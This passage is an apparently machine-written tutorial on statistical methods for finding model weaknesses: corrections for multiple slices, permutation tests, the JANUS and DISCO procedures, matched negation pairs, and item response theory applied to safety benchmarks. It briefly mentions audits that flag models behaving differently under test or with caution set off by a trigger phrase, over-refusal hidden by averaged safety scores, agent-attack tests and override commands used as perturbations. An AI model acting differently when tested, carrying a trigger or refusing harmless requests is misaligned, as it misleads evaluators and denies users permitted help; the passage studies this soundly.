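The ten reruns lowered the estimated negation shortfall from 12 points to about 9, which removed some of the winner's curse. But they used the same items, so any bad luck in the choice of items still affects the estimate.

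### Correcting for the number of slices

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. For a z of −2.17 it is 0.03, counting unusually high scores as well as low ones. That would be significant at the usual 0.05 threshold if negation were the only slice tested. But if none of the 60 slices had a real effect, about three would have p-values below 0.05 by chance (60 × 0.05), and the probability that at least one would have a p-value of 0.03 or lower is about 84% if the slices are independent.

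The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 60 slices it is 0.05 / 60 = 0.0008, which keeps the chance of any false report to at most 5%. The negation slice would meet this threshold only if the model had got 23 or fewer of the 37 items right, and it got 26. The reruns' z of −2.31 has a p-value of 0.02, which also misses the threshold, so negation is still only a candidate for a systematic failure.

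Holm's procedure offers the same protection and detects at least as much. As *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) describes, the procedure compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 60, the next smallest with 0.05 / 59, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure has a different aim. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported patterns that are false. The evaluator follows these steps:

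1. Choose the highest acceptable false discovery rate, q, such as 0.10.
2. Rank the p-values of all the slices tested from smallest to largest.
3. Give each rank a limit of rank × q / number of slices.
4. Find the highest-numbered rank whose p-value is at or below its limit.
5. Report the slice at that rank and every slice with a smaller p-value.

Suppose an evaluator tests ten slices of another invented model with q = 0.10, and the other six p-values are all above 0.20:

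| Rank | p-value | Limit | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.04 | No |

The slice at rank 2 misses its own limit, but the evaluator still reports it because the slice at rank 3 passes. Bonferroni's threshold would be 0.005, so only the first slice would pass.

With 60 slices and q = 0.10, the negation slice would pass only if at least 18 slices passed, including it, because the limit first reaches 0.03 at rank 18.

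Benjamini-Hochberg suits an exploratory search, where the evaluator will test the reported patterns again and can tolerate a few false leads. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) uses it for this reason. Bonferroni or Holm is better when a single false report would do serious harm, for example if a company might withdraw a model because of it. Benjamini-Hochberg controls the false discovery rate only on average over many searches, so if one search reports two patterns, they may both be false.

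The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of related ones. The Benjamini-Yekutieli version is valid however the tests are related, but it is much stricter. With 60 tests, it divides every limit by 4.68. *HistGramBench* (2026) adds this version as a check on its comparisons of six models.

All of these corrections require an honest count of the slices tested, including any that someone tried and dropped. Some tools leave the correction to the user. *EvalTree* (2025), for example, arranges a benchmark's items in a tree of capabilities and tests one branch after another without correcting for the number of tests. If a person or a language model reads the failures and suggests a shared pattern, such as negation, nobody can count the other patterns they would have suggested had the failures been different. The evaluator then has to test the suggestion on items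 that were not used to form it.

### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test gives a p-value without assuming a bell curve, which helps with small slices. The evaluator keeps the model's results fixed, shuffles which items carry the slice's label, and recalculates the gap. The slice keeps its size in every shuffle, because small slices produce large gaps by chance much more often than large slices do.

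Suppose a model fails 5 of 20 items, and 4 of those failures are in a slice of 6. There are 15,504 ways to choose which 5 items fail, and 216 of them put at least 4 failures in the slice. No arrangement gives an equally large gap in failure rates in the other direction, so the p-value is 216 / 15,504, or 0.014. With more items, a computer can calculate the p-value exactly or estimate it from many random shuffles.

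To account for testing many slices, the evaluator can shuffle the errors, recalculate every slice's gap, record the largest, and repeat this thousands of times. Under this procedure, called the max-T method, an observed gap passes if it is larger than 95% of the recorded maximums. Overlapping slices still overlap in every shuffle, so the method penalizes near-duplicates less heavily than Bonferroni does. If the slices differ greatly in size, z-scores are better to compare than raw gaps, because the smallest slices would otherwise produce most of the maximums.

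Shuffling treats all items as interchangeable, which they usually aren't. If negation items are harder for every model, a simple shuffle will detect a gap that isn't specific to this model. The evaluator can avoid this by shuffling only among items of similar difficulty. Items that come in groups, such as translations of one question, should be shuffled as a unit.

### JANUS and its decoys

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) builds these ideas into a procedure called JANUS. It starts with a fixed list of yes/no properties, such as whether a question is long. The auditor must define these properties before looking at any errors, and then splits the items into a discovery set and a holdout set.

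For each property, JANUS calculates the error rate among discovery items that have it minus the rate among those that don't. It then creates decoys by picking properties at random and shuffling their labels, keeping the slice sizes the same. Any gap in a decoy is due to chance. For each possible threshold, JANUS estimates what share of the real properties that pass would be false:

estimated false share = (real properties / decoys) × decoys that pass / real properties that pass

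Suppose 6 of 10 properties and 8 of 200 decoys pass a threshold. The estimate is (10 / 200) × 8 / 6, or about 7%. JANUS uses the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate at or below 10%. It then confirms a property only if the gap on the holdout set has the same direction and is at least 10 points.

To test JANUS on a known pattern, Repantis and colleagues wrote 160 questions that asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to find a renewal code in a set of linked tables. Some questions needed one lookup to get from a project to its code, and others needed a chain of three. The model got 102 right, and JANUS confirmed six of the ten properties:

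| Property | Errors with it | Errors without it | Discovery gap (points) | Holdout gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chain | 65.0% | 7.5% | 67 | 48 |
| Long chain, indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% | 55 | 42 |
| Long chain, indirect question, similar names | 70.0% | 31.4% | 44 | 34 |
| Long chain, similar names | 62.5% | 27.5% | 27 | 42 |
| Long chain, tables flattened into text | 57.5% | 29.2% | 27 | 30 |
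| Needed rows near the ends of tables | 22.5% | 50.0% | −25 | −30 |

In several of the long-chain errors, the model gave a code from partway along the chain instead of the final one.

JANUS confirmed none of the properties it tested on samples from two public benchmarks. On MuSiQue, whose questions combine facts from several paragraphs, the model got 84 of 150 right, and none of seven properties passed the discovery stage. On LongBench v2, a test of reading long documents, the model got 56 of 115 right, and none of 41 properties passed. SliceLine, a tool that searches for slices with high error rates, still found slices of LongBench v2 with error rates of 85% to 93%.

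In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, 20 of 34 properties had discovery gaps of at least 10 points, but only one beat 95% of the decoys. Its gap shrank from 36 points on the discovery items to 5 on the holdout items.

Standard methods did at least as well as the decoys. Benjamini-Hochberg with q = 0.10, applied to exact permutation p-values, selected the same six properties in the controlled test and none on the benchmarks. In the controlled test, Max-T selected three properties and an uncorrected threshold of 0.05 selected four. Benjamini-Hochberg could select more than the uncorrected test because its p-value cutoff rises to 0.06 when six of ten properties pass.

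Repantis and colleagues also shuffled the errors 50,000 times, so any confirmed pattern had to be false. With the settings used for the three audits, JANUS confirmed at least one false pattern in 2.6% to 8.5% of trials, compared with 1.4% to 1.6% for Benjamini-Hochberg with the same holdout check. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 cut JANUS's rate on LongBench v2 from 8.4% to 3.7%. Exact permutation tests with Benjamini-Hochberg are therefore the better choice for fixed yes/no properties, and the holdout check is worth adding to either method.

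### When an AI does the searching

Developers increasingly have one AI model investigate another. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often the patterns found this way are false. The tasks included finding dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, and prompts for which an image model draws too many cats of one colour. After each investigation, they tested every reported pattern with 100 new queries to estimate the false discovery rate.

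They compared five methods that relied on an AI's judgment without a statistical test. Self-report means asking the target model about its own behaviour. Uniform probing covers a fixed set of topics, and repeated-sample probing does the same with several outputs per query. Adaptive red teaming searches for unusual cases. An investigator agent chooses its queries as it goes and keeps a research log.

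| Method | False discovery rate, text tasks | False discovery rate, image tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 93% | 67% |
| Uniform probing | 70% | 67% |
| Repeated-sample probing | 63% | 59% |
| Adaptive red teaming | 45% | 51% |
| Investigator agent | 27% | 53% |

Madras and colleagues then used half of each method's queries to find patterns and half to test them with a version of Benjamini-Hochberg that uses e-values. An e-value is like the payout from a $1 bet against the claim that there is no pattern. If the claim is true, the bet returns $1 or less on average, so a large payout is evidence of a pattern. An investigator can multiply the e-values from successive batches of new queries, and so keep collecting evidence without invalidating the test.

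With 20 hypotheses and a target false discovery rate of 10%, a hypothesis reported alone needs an e-value of at least 200, while five reported together need at least 40 each. This correction lowered average false discovery rates to 0–2% on text tasks and 7–19% on image tasks, but it also reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average.

DISCO, the method Madras and colleagues propose, recovers the lost discoveries by dropping weak hypotheses early and correcting only for the number it tests. To keep the guarantee, it limits how much the investigator can learn from earlier results when choosing what to test next. It made about seven true discoveries per search on both kinds of task, with a false discovery rate of 1% or less, while the best uncorrected method made about four.

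A simpler method tested each hypothesis in batches but did not correct for the number of hypotheses. It did almost as well, with 7.9 true discoveries on text tasks, 5.9 on image tasks and a false discovery rate of about 1% on both. In simulations where real patterns were rare, its false discovery rate exceeded the target, so the target is not guaranteed. But on the text and image tasks, much of the improvement seems to have come from testing each hypothesis on enough new outputs rather than from the correction.

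### Grouping items by which models fail them

An evaluator can group items by which models fail them instead of by their text. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) did this with 18 models and 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks. It kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four leading models had failed, and represented each by its pattern of passes and failures, with a small contribution from its text. Clustering sorted these tasks into 25 groups, most of which contained tasks from several benchmarks.

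To test whether the groups were useful for a new model, Saban rebuilt them without each model in turn, then tried to rank the omitted model's weaknesses from a few tasks. On a scale where 1 is the correct order and 0 is no relation to it, the ranking scored 0.81 with 50 tasks spread across the groups, 0.64 with 50 spread across the benchmarks, and 0.34 with 50 chosen at random. With 100 tasks, spreading them across the benchmarks scored slightly higher than spreading them across the groups, at 0.76 compared with 0.74.

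The evidence that the groups represent real weaknesses is less convincing. Saban shuffled each model's results 1,000 times, and the tasks never fitted their groups as well as they did in the real data. But the software had chosen those groups to fit the real data, which put the shuffled data at a disadvantage. A fairer test would rebuild the groups after every shuffle. The groups' names are also unreliable. When a second language model checked sampled tasks from an earlier set of 15 groups, it judged that only 55% matched their group's name.

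Some groups may reflect scoring faults. At least one of the four leading models failed 91% of the sampled MMLU questions and 98% of the tasks from MBPP, a set of short programming problems, which is implausible for models this strong. In a group about business governance, GPT-5.4-nano failed every question, while the older Llama 3 70B failed only 7%. Saban's own software scored the newer models, but the older models' results came from a public leaderboard, so the group may reflect a difference between the two scoring procedures.

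Grouping by behaviour can also help expose such faults. In a separate test of attacks on AI agents, one group consisted of attacks that a language model judge had marked as successful in 73% to 100% of cases, though the agents had run no network commands.

### Overlapping slices and confounded properties

Several reported patterns may be one pattern under different names. Five of the six patterns that JANUS confirmed involve long chains, including "long chain, tables flattened into text". Their error rates imply that, among the 80 long-chain questions, the model failed 57.5% of those with flattened tables and 72.5% of the others. Flattening therefore did not make long-chain questions harder in this sample, and the slice had more errors because of the long chains.

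An evaluator can detect this by comparing items that differ in one property but share the other, or by including both properties in one regression. For the negation slice, the evaluator would compare negation items with ordinary items that have the same correct answer and subject. If nearly every negation item has "No" as its answer, the evaluator can't tell from the existing items whether the negation or the "No" answer explains the failures.

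### What a null result means in a small slice

A slice that fails a corrected test may still contain a real weakness. If the invented model's true shortfall on negation were exactly the 12.2 points measured, a slice of 37 items would pass the Bonferroni threshold only about one time in eight. For an 80% chance of passing, the true shortfall would have to be about 23 points.

The JANUS results on public benchmarks have the same limitation. In simulations with the same numbers of items and properties, JANUS confirmed a true gap of 5 to 15 points less than 10% of the time. It confirmed gaps 80% of the time only when they reached about 37 points with the MuSiQue settings and 47 points with the LongBench v2 settings. Finding nothing on those benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that the model has no moderate weaknesses there.

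*How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* sensibly draws a conclusion from a test only if the test had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a stated size. Otherwise, it reports just the estimate and its interval. Following that rule here, the evaluator should report the negation shortfall as 12 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 23. The evaluator should also say that negation was one of 60 slices examined, so both the estimate and the interval are probably too high.

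## Confirming a suspected failure on new items

Reanalyzing the same answers cannot make the estimate of the negation shortfall much more precise or undo the search that found it. New questions can help with both problems, because they add data and because a pattern that arose by luck in the old items would reappear only by chance. If the evaluator tests only one prediction on the new questions, the usual 5% threshold applies without a correction for the other 59 slices.

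### Fixing the study in advance

That advantage disappears if the evaluator makes choices after seeing the new results. If the gap turned out to be small, someone could leave out the questions with "never", add some with "unlikely", or try another prompt, and each choice would give chance another opportunity. The evaluator should therefore write the plan down first, preferably in a dated file that colleagues can check. For negation, it might look like this:

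- **Kind of item:** multiple-choice questions that contain "not" or "n't". Words such as "never" and "except" do not count.
- **Prediction:** the model gets fewer questions right with the negation than without it.
- **Sample:** 200 pairs of questions, with one answer to each version and no testing until all the answers are in.
- **Settings:** the same model version, temperature and scoring rule as before. Five prompt wordings cover 40 pairs each, and both questions in a pair use the same wording.
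- **Analysis:** McNemar's test with a two-sided threshold of 5%. Unreadable answers count as wrong.
- **Exclusions:** reviewers remove faulty pairs before the model answers any of them.

An evaluator who breaks the rule against early testing by testing after every 40 pairs and stopping at the first significant result raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%. Evaluators who want to check results early can use e-values, which allow for repeated testing.

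The plan should also state what result would count against the weakness. A non-significant result would not be enough, but a 95% interval that excluded every gap above 5 points would be good evidence that the problem is minor.

The model must not have seen either the plain or the negated version of a new item in training. If the evaluator makes pairs by adding negations to published questions, the model may have memorized the originals, and it would then do better on the plain versions for a reason unrelated to negation. The evaluator also has to keep every sound pair, because writing 400 pairs and keeping the 200 with the most interesting results would again select for results that may be due to chance.

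### Pairs that differ only in the negation

Matched pairs help test whether negation itself causes the errors. Each pair contains two versions of one question that differ only in the suspected cause, such as "Which of these numbers is not even?" and "Which of these numbers is odd?" If 200 new negation items were instead compared with 200 unrelated ordinary ones, a gap in accuracy could mean that the negation items were about harder subjects. The options and the correct answer are the same in both versions of a matched pair, so a preference for option A would affect both about equally. Deleting "not" to create the second version would work less well, because the correct answer would change and several options might become correct.

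Two people should answer each version without seeing the answer key or the other version. If they disagree with each other or with the key, the evaluator should fix or drop the pair.

It is harder to check that the negated version is not more difficult for some other reason, such as being longer or clumsier. A third version that changes about as many words without adding a negation, such as "Which of the following is an odd number?", can help test this. If the model loses as many points on that version, the rewording is the problem. Human answers also help, because if people lose 12 points on the negated versions too, the questions are probably confusing for everyone.

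Software that generates altered questions makes many mistakes. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (August 2026), Golsefid used a language model to produce 5,673 altered versions of 100 school mathematics problems. Automatic checks rejected 1,200 of them, about one in five. Most of the checks on meaning also relied on language models, and Golsefid did not validate those checks against human judgments, so some faulty versions may have passed.

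Comparing two versions of the same problem can reveal a large effect. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 38 models problems from a graduate economics exam, with and without a red herring. When the models did not have to explain their answers, they got 55.2% right without the red herring and 43.6% right with it. Their answers were about equally stable across five rounds in both conditions, which suggests that the extra errors were not just random variation between runs.

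### How many pairs to write

A pair is discordant if the model gets one version right and the other wrong. Pairs with two right answers or two wrong ones do not show which version is harder. If negation made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to favour either version, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the results are from an even split:

z = (pairs with only the plain version right − pairs with only the negated version right) / √(number of discordant pairs)

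To have an 80% chance of exceeding the 5% threshold of 1.96, a study needs an expected z of about 2.8. The number of pairs required is therefore

pairs ≈ 2.8² × discordant share / gap²

The evaluator has to estimate both quantities beforehand. The search probably inflated the original gap, so it is safer to plan for a smaller one, say 10 points.

The earlier reruns help predict the discordant share. On the 37 sound negation items, the average of p(1 − p) was 0.067, so two runs of the same question would give different results about 2 × 0.067 = 13% of the time. If negation turned another 10% of the pairs from right to wrong, the discordant share would be about 23%. Rounding this up to 25% gives 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.10² = 196 pairs, which the evaluator rounds up to 200.

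| Expected gap (points) | Discordant share | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 49 |
| 10 | 15% | 118 |
| 10 | 25% | 196 |
| 10 | 35% | 274 |
| 5 | 25% | 784 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of pairs needed to detect it. If the true gap were only 5 points, a study with 200 pairs would detect it less than a third of the time.

These numbers assume independent pairs, so the evaluator would need more of them if many came from the same template.

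### The result for the invented model

The invented model answers the 200 new pairs as follows:

| | Negated version right | Negated version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain version right | 142 | 34 | 176 |
| Plain version wrong | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| Total | 152 | 48 | 200 |

There are 44 discordant pairs, so

z = (34 − 10) / √44 = 3.62

If negation made no difference, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.0004, by an exact calculation. That would have passed even the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0008 for 60 slices.

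The model got 88% of the plain versions and 76% of the negated ones right, a gap of 12 points. Its standard error is

√((44 / 200 − 0.12²) / 200) = 0.032

or 3.2 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 6 to 18. An analysis that ignored the pairing would have given a standard error of 3.8 points. Pairing therefore improved the precision only a little here, and its main benefit was to rule out differences in subject matter.

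The failure is real, but the gap is smaller than the 21 points first measured. Wrong answer keys accounted for about 5 points of the original gap. The rest of the decrease, about 4 points, may come from the winner's curse or from harder subjects among the old negation items.

General difficulty could still explain part of the gap. Its effect on the old negation items was about 3 points, estimated using item response theory. The whole interval from 6 to 18 points is above that, so difficulty is unlikely to explain all of the gap. Giving the new pairs to other models would test this directly.

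The evaluator could get a more precise estimate without writing more questions by doing extra runs. If run noise is similar to that on the old negation items, four runs of each version would lower the standard error from 3.2 points to about 2.3.

### Finding the part of the slice that causes the trouble

A 12-point gap is an average, so the model may handle most negations well and fail on a much narrower kind of question. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (May 2026), Kim, Gu and colleagues found some extremely narrow failures while studying how to measure very high accuracy, such as 99.999%, which allows one failure in 100,000 questions.

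They turned nine GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, and generated about 100,000 versions of each. Three small models answered every version many times. A failure meant that the most common of several sampled answers was wrong or tied. In some templates, one value of one parameter was present in most of the failures:

| Model | Value | Share of possible values | Share of failures |
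|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1 cup of water in a sugar-to-water ratio | 1 in 15 | 86% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2/7 of the golf or tennis balls are blue | 1 in 31 | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 35 units of farmland | 1 in 9 | 81% |

Kim and colleagues measured this concentration as the share of failures that would have to move to other values of a parameter for all its values to have equal numbers of failures. For Gemini on the farmland template, this share rose from 75% with votes of eight answers to 97% with votes of 16, using the most concentrated parameter each time. Larger votes remove occasional failures, so those that remain mostly repeat across samples. The concentration grew in nearly all the templates. The exception was a popcorn problem, where it hardly changed for Qwen or Gemini.

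With 24 answers per vote, nearly all of Gemini's remaining failures on the farmland template involved one multiplication, 35 × 43. With 16 answers, its majority answer was wrong on about 0.1% of the template's questions. But 35 × 43 appears in only one question in 540, so the model must have failed about half of the questions that contained it. A test of a few hundred random questions could easily have missed this failure.

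Kim and colleagues also used the concentration of failures to reduce the number of questions needed. Measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error a tenth that size would take about 10 million random questions. Their method starts with random questions, shifts the sampling towards values that produced failures, and repeats this ten times. It then weights each result to correct for the oversampling. If half of the sampled questions contained 35 × 43, for example, each of those questions would count 1/270 as much as a question in a random sample. An evaluator who writes many negation items has to make the same correction before estimating the model's overall failure rate.

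The method needed up to 156 times fewer questions than random sampling on the farmland template. On other templates, the reduction ranged from none to about 17-fold, and it was small where the failures were spread out. The results exclude nine combinations of model and template that had no failures when eight answers were put to a vote, and cover only small models on school mathematics.

The evaluator could likewise look for something in common among the 34 pairs where only the plain version was right. Perhaps most of them contain two negations. The evaluator would need to test this pattern on another set of pairs, as with any pattern found by searching.

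The same applies to explanations of how the model goes wrong. Kim and colleagues read the answers and saw Qwen repeatedly convert cups to teaspoons when the problem did not require it. The answers to the negation items may give similar clues, but a model's written reasoning does not always show what produced its answer. The matched pairs show that the negated wording makes the invented model fail more often, but not whether it overlooks "not" or reads the word and then reasons badly. The evaluator could test the first explanation by writing "NOT" in capitals in new pairs. If the gap closed, overlooking the word would become the more likely cause.

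### Requiring the model to be right every time

Some tests check for unreliable behaviour by requiring several right answers in a row. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 text and image questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). A model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly four times each, for a total of 16 right answers.

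The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try, but passed an average of only 86% of the families. Kelly and colleagues call this a substantial lack of reliability, which it is for someone who needs the right answer every time. But the drop does not show that the failures are systematic, because requiring 16 successes lowers the score even when every error is random.

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of the questions correctly on a single try. If its errors were independent and equally likely on every question, it would pass

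0.978¹⁶ = 0.70

or 70% of the families. It actually passed 92.4%. Random errors would therefore have caused a much larger drop than the one observed. The evidence of a stable pattern is that the score fell so little, which means that the errors were bunched in a few families. For example, a model that was always right on 92% of the families and right 72.5% of the time on the rest would have about the same two scores as Astra.

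The same calculation for single-try scores between 96% and 98% predicts that 52% to 72% of families would pass, also well below the observed average of 86%. An evaluator who has the individual answers could make a better comparison by shuffling the right and wrong answers among the families many times and counting how many families pass by chance.

Errors that cluster in some families still do not establish a systematic failure of one model, because those families may be harder for every model or have an ambiguous question. Faisal reports that even human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, and if their errors were independent, they would pass only 21% of the families.

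Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries. The benchmark therefore concentrates on questions that are difficult for models, and its error rates do not apply to easy questions in general. Some of those failures may also have been due to chance.

About 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, 316 of the 544 questions (58%) include an image. Part of the 73% therefore reflects the mix of questions. The questions are grouped into families, and Rojas notes that the confidence intervals account for this by resampling whole families.

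### Other models and later versions

The invented model's result may not apply to other models, even those with similar scores. Golsefid found clear differences between models by changing the mathematics problems in seven ways, at up to five levels of severity. Six of the changes were meant to leave the answer the same, and the seventh made the problem impossible to answer. A model's collapse point was the lowest severity level at which its accuracy fell below 80% of its accuracy on the original problems.

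| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | None | None | None | None |
| Typing errors | None | None | None | Level 2 |
| Formatting | None | None | None | None |
| Irrelevant sentences | None | None | Level 1 | None |
| Longer context | None | None | Level 3 | None |
| Conflicting instructions | Level 5 | Level 5 | Level 2 | Level 4 |
| Unanswerable question | Level 3 | Level 3 | Level 3 | Level 5 |

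GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored similarly on the original problems, at 89% and 94%. Adding even the mildest level of irrelevant sentences made GPT-4o mini's accuracy collapse, while Gemini's did not collapse at any level. Their overall scores would not have predicted this difference. The strongest model also did not always do best. Phi-4-mini recognized impossible premises 47% of the time, compared with 7% to 8% for the other three models.

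The exact collapse points are less certain. Each model answered each altered version only once, and all the versions came from the same 100 original problems. Golsefid compared average accuracy on the versions that passed the checks with average accuracy on all the originals. If the checks rejected more versions of hard problems than of easy ones, the remaining versions would be easier and a collapse could go unnoticed. Comparing each version with its own original would avoid this problem.

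Some of the conflicting instructions were commands to ignore or override the task, and a model that obeyed them lost the point. But when such a command appears in the user's own message, it isn't obvious that a model should always ignore it. A change to an item can therefore alter what a good answer would be, even if the mathematics stays the same.

The evaluator should also test later versions of the invented model. Companies sometimes update a model without changing its name, so the evaluator should record the exact version and the date. If the developer trains the model on the 200 pairs, the gap may close on those pairs but remain on others. Keeping some pairs private makes this easier to detect. Kelly and colleagues kept 432 of their 544 questions private for similar reasons.

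Measuring an improvement also takes more data than finding the original gap. If the old and new versions of the model each answered a separate set of 200 pairs, the change in the gap would have a standard error of about √2 × 3.2 = 4.5 points. A drop in the gap from 12 points to 6 would then be only 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

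## Judging which checks a published benchmark has made

Most people learn about a model's weaknesses from a published report and cannot rerun the tests, so they have to work out which checks the researchers made. They cannot tell just from a report's use of item response theory (IRT), because researchers mostly use IRT for purposes other than explaining a model's failures.

### From human test-takers to leaderboards

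In *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016) brought IRT into language processing. Nearly 1,000 online workers answered each of two sets of 90 items, judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The researchers then removed items that fitted the statistical model poorly or barely separated strong workers from weak ones, which left 124 of the 180.

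They used the rest to compare a neural network with the workers. On easy items where the second sentence followed from the first, the network was 96.5% accurate but ranked only at the 45th percentile of the workers, because people found these items easy too. On harder items with a contradiction, it was 78.9% accurate and ranked at the 96th percentile. A human reference group like this can expose a weakness that every model shares.

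In *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative* (2021), Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues proposed leaderboards that estimate each model's skill and each item's difficulty together. They used this approach to study how reliable rankings are, find annotation errors, and detect overfitting, where developers tune a model too closely to a test.

### Adaptive tests

Much of the later work is on getting the same score from fewer items. For example, Kipnis and colleagues cut six benchmarks from a total of 28,632 items to less than 3% of that, according to a summary by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues.

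An adaptive test goes further by choosing different items for each model. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, built one from the results of 102 models. It repeats three steps:

1. Estimate the model's ability from its answers so far.
2. Calculate how much information each unused item would add, which is a² × P(1 − P), where a is the item's discrimination and P is the model's predicted chance of success.
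3. Give the model the most informative item and score the answer.

The test stops after a set number of items or once the ability estimate is precise enough. P(1 − P), where P is the model's probability of answering an item correctly, is largest at P = 0.5, so the test gives harder items to stronger models.

Hofmann and colleagues tested this on models at many stages of training by checking how well a model's result on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that tests a similar ability. With 10 items per benchmark, predictions based on accuracy on random items were off by 20.0 places on average, and predictions based on the adaptive test were off by 10.1. With 500 items, the errors were 9.1 and 8.3, so the adaptive test helps most when there are few items.

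The test also depends on the models used to calibrate it. If none of them could solve a group of items, their results don't show which of those items are hardest, so the test may measure a much stronger new model poorly.

### What researchers use the methods for

Desai and colleagues write that AI research uses IRT mainly to measure models' abilities and make benchmarks more efficient. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes earlier work similarly, listing item difficulty, saturated datasets, leaderboard rankings and the cost of testing. More recent examples fit this description. Takayama and Shimizu improve estimates of ability, NIST's AI 800-3 narrows confidence intervals, and *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) cuts the number of items about 100-fold on some safety benchmarks.

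But many studies do diagnose problems, usually with the test. Land and Bikel looked for wrong answer keys, and *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* has a similar aim. Desai and colleagues used IRT to check whether pairs of benchmarks measure the same thing. They hid a fifth of the answers and compared whether one shared ability or a separate ability for each benchmark predicted them better.

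In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied 11 benchmarks with 41,871 items in total and concluded that many items were too easy for leading models, some had probably leaked into training data, and some science questions were flawed. However, they estimated four parameters for each item from the answers of only 12 models, far too few to tell which of these problems, if any, an individual item has. An item with a low upper limit on success could be flawed or too hard for all 12 models. A high lower limit could mean that the models had memorized the answer or that weak models happened to favour the correct option.

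Zhou and colleagues then used their estimates to build a shorter test from the 1,000 most informative items. Among the stronger models, the rank correlation with human preferences was 0.90 for the shorter test and 0.24 for the full set of items. These figures imply a comparison of seven models, in which the shorter test ordered 20 of the 21 pairs as the human voters did, and the full set ordered 13 that way. The result is promising, but seven models are too few to show that the method works generally.

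Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied a similar formula to whole benchmarks instead of items:

score = logistic(slope × (model's capability − benchmark's difficulty))

Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, mainly to track AI progress. The differences between actual and predicted scores also give some indication of where particular models are unusually strong or weak. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which includes images. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that developers specialize. Some of the scores came from outside sources that used different software for different models, which could also have contributed to the differences.

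Studies of models therefore use IRT mainly to get cheaper scores and better rankings, but that is not its main use in studies of tests. Studies that use it to find where a particular model fails, such as the map by Luo and colleagues, are much rarer.

### Item Response Theory for AI Safety

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (August 2026), Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied what benchmarks measure, how to shorten them, and how to audit individual models. They ran 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. Each model answered each item once, at temperature zero. Removing unusable items left 5,067. To analyze what the benchmarks measure, they used only the 134 models with a valid score on every remaining item.

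That analysis produced the three factors of refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, ranked the models very similarly, with a correlation of 0.89. Both tended to rank models in the opposite order to OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. If the three benchmarks were averaged, these opposing scores would partly cancel out, so a model that refuses far too much could still get an ordinary safety score.

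The evidence for at least two factors is strong, but a third is less certain. When the researchers fitted the individual items directly, two factors scored best on one standard criterion, and adding a third improved predictions for held-out models less than half as much as adding the second.

The factors also match how the benchmarks were scored. Language models judged all four benchmarks in the refusal factor. Software that searches for particular strings scored both benchmarks in the contextual harm factor, and other automatic classifiers or similarity measures scored the two in the truthfulness factor. With only eight benchmarks, this may be a coincidence, but Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks sharing a scoring format sometimes agree more than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing. Rescoring the same answers with a different method would show how much of each factor comes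 from the scoring. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say their factor names are not necessarily validated.

For HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, about ten adaptively chosen items ranked models almost as the full benchmarks did, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 and 97% to 99% fewer items. Much of that reduction comes from accepting a small sample. Adaptive selection had 18% to 34% less error than random selection with ten items, but with 50 items, random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

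The audits examined whether a model was behaving differently because of the test and whether a company had changed the model behind a service.

| Audit | What the auditor compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Person fit | The pattern of answers with the pattern expected at that ability | Flagged 90% of runs with extra caution on one category, 97% with caution set off by a trigger phrase, and 35% with caution on every item |
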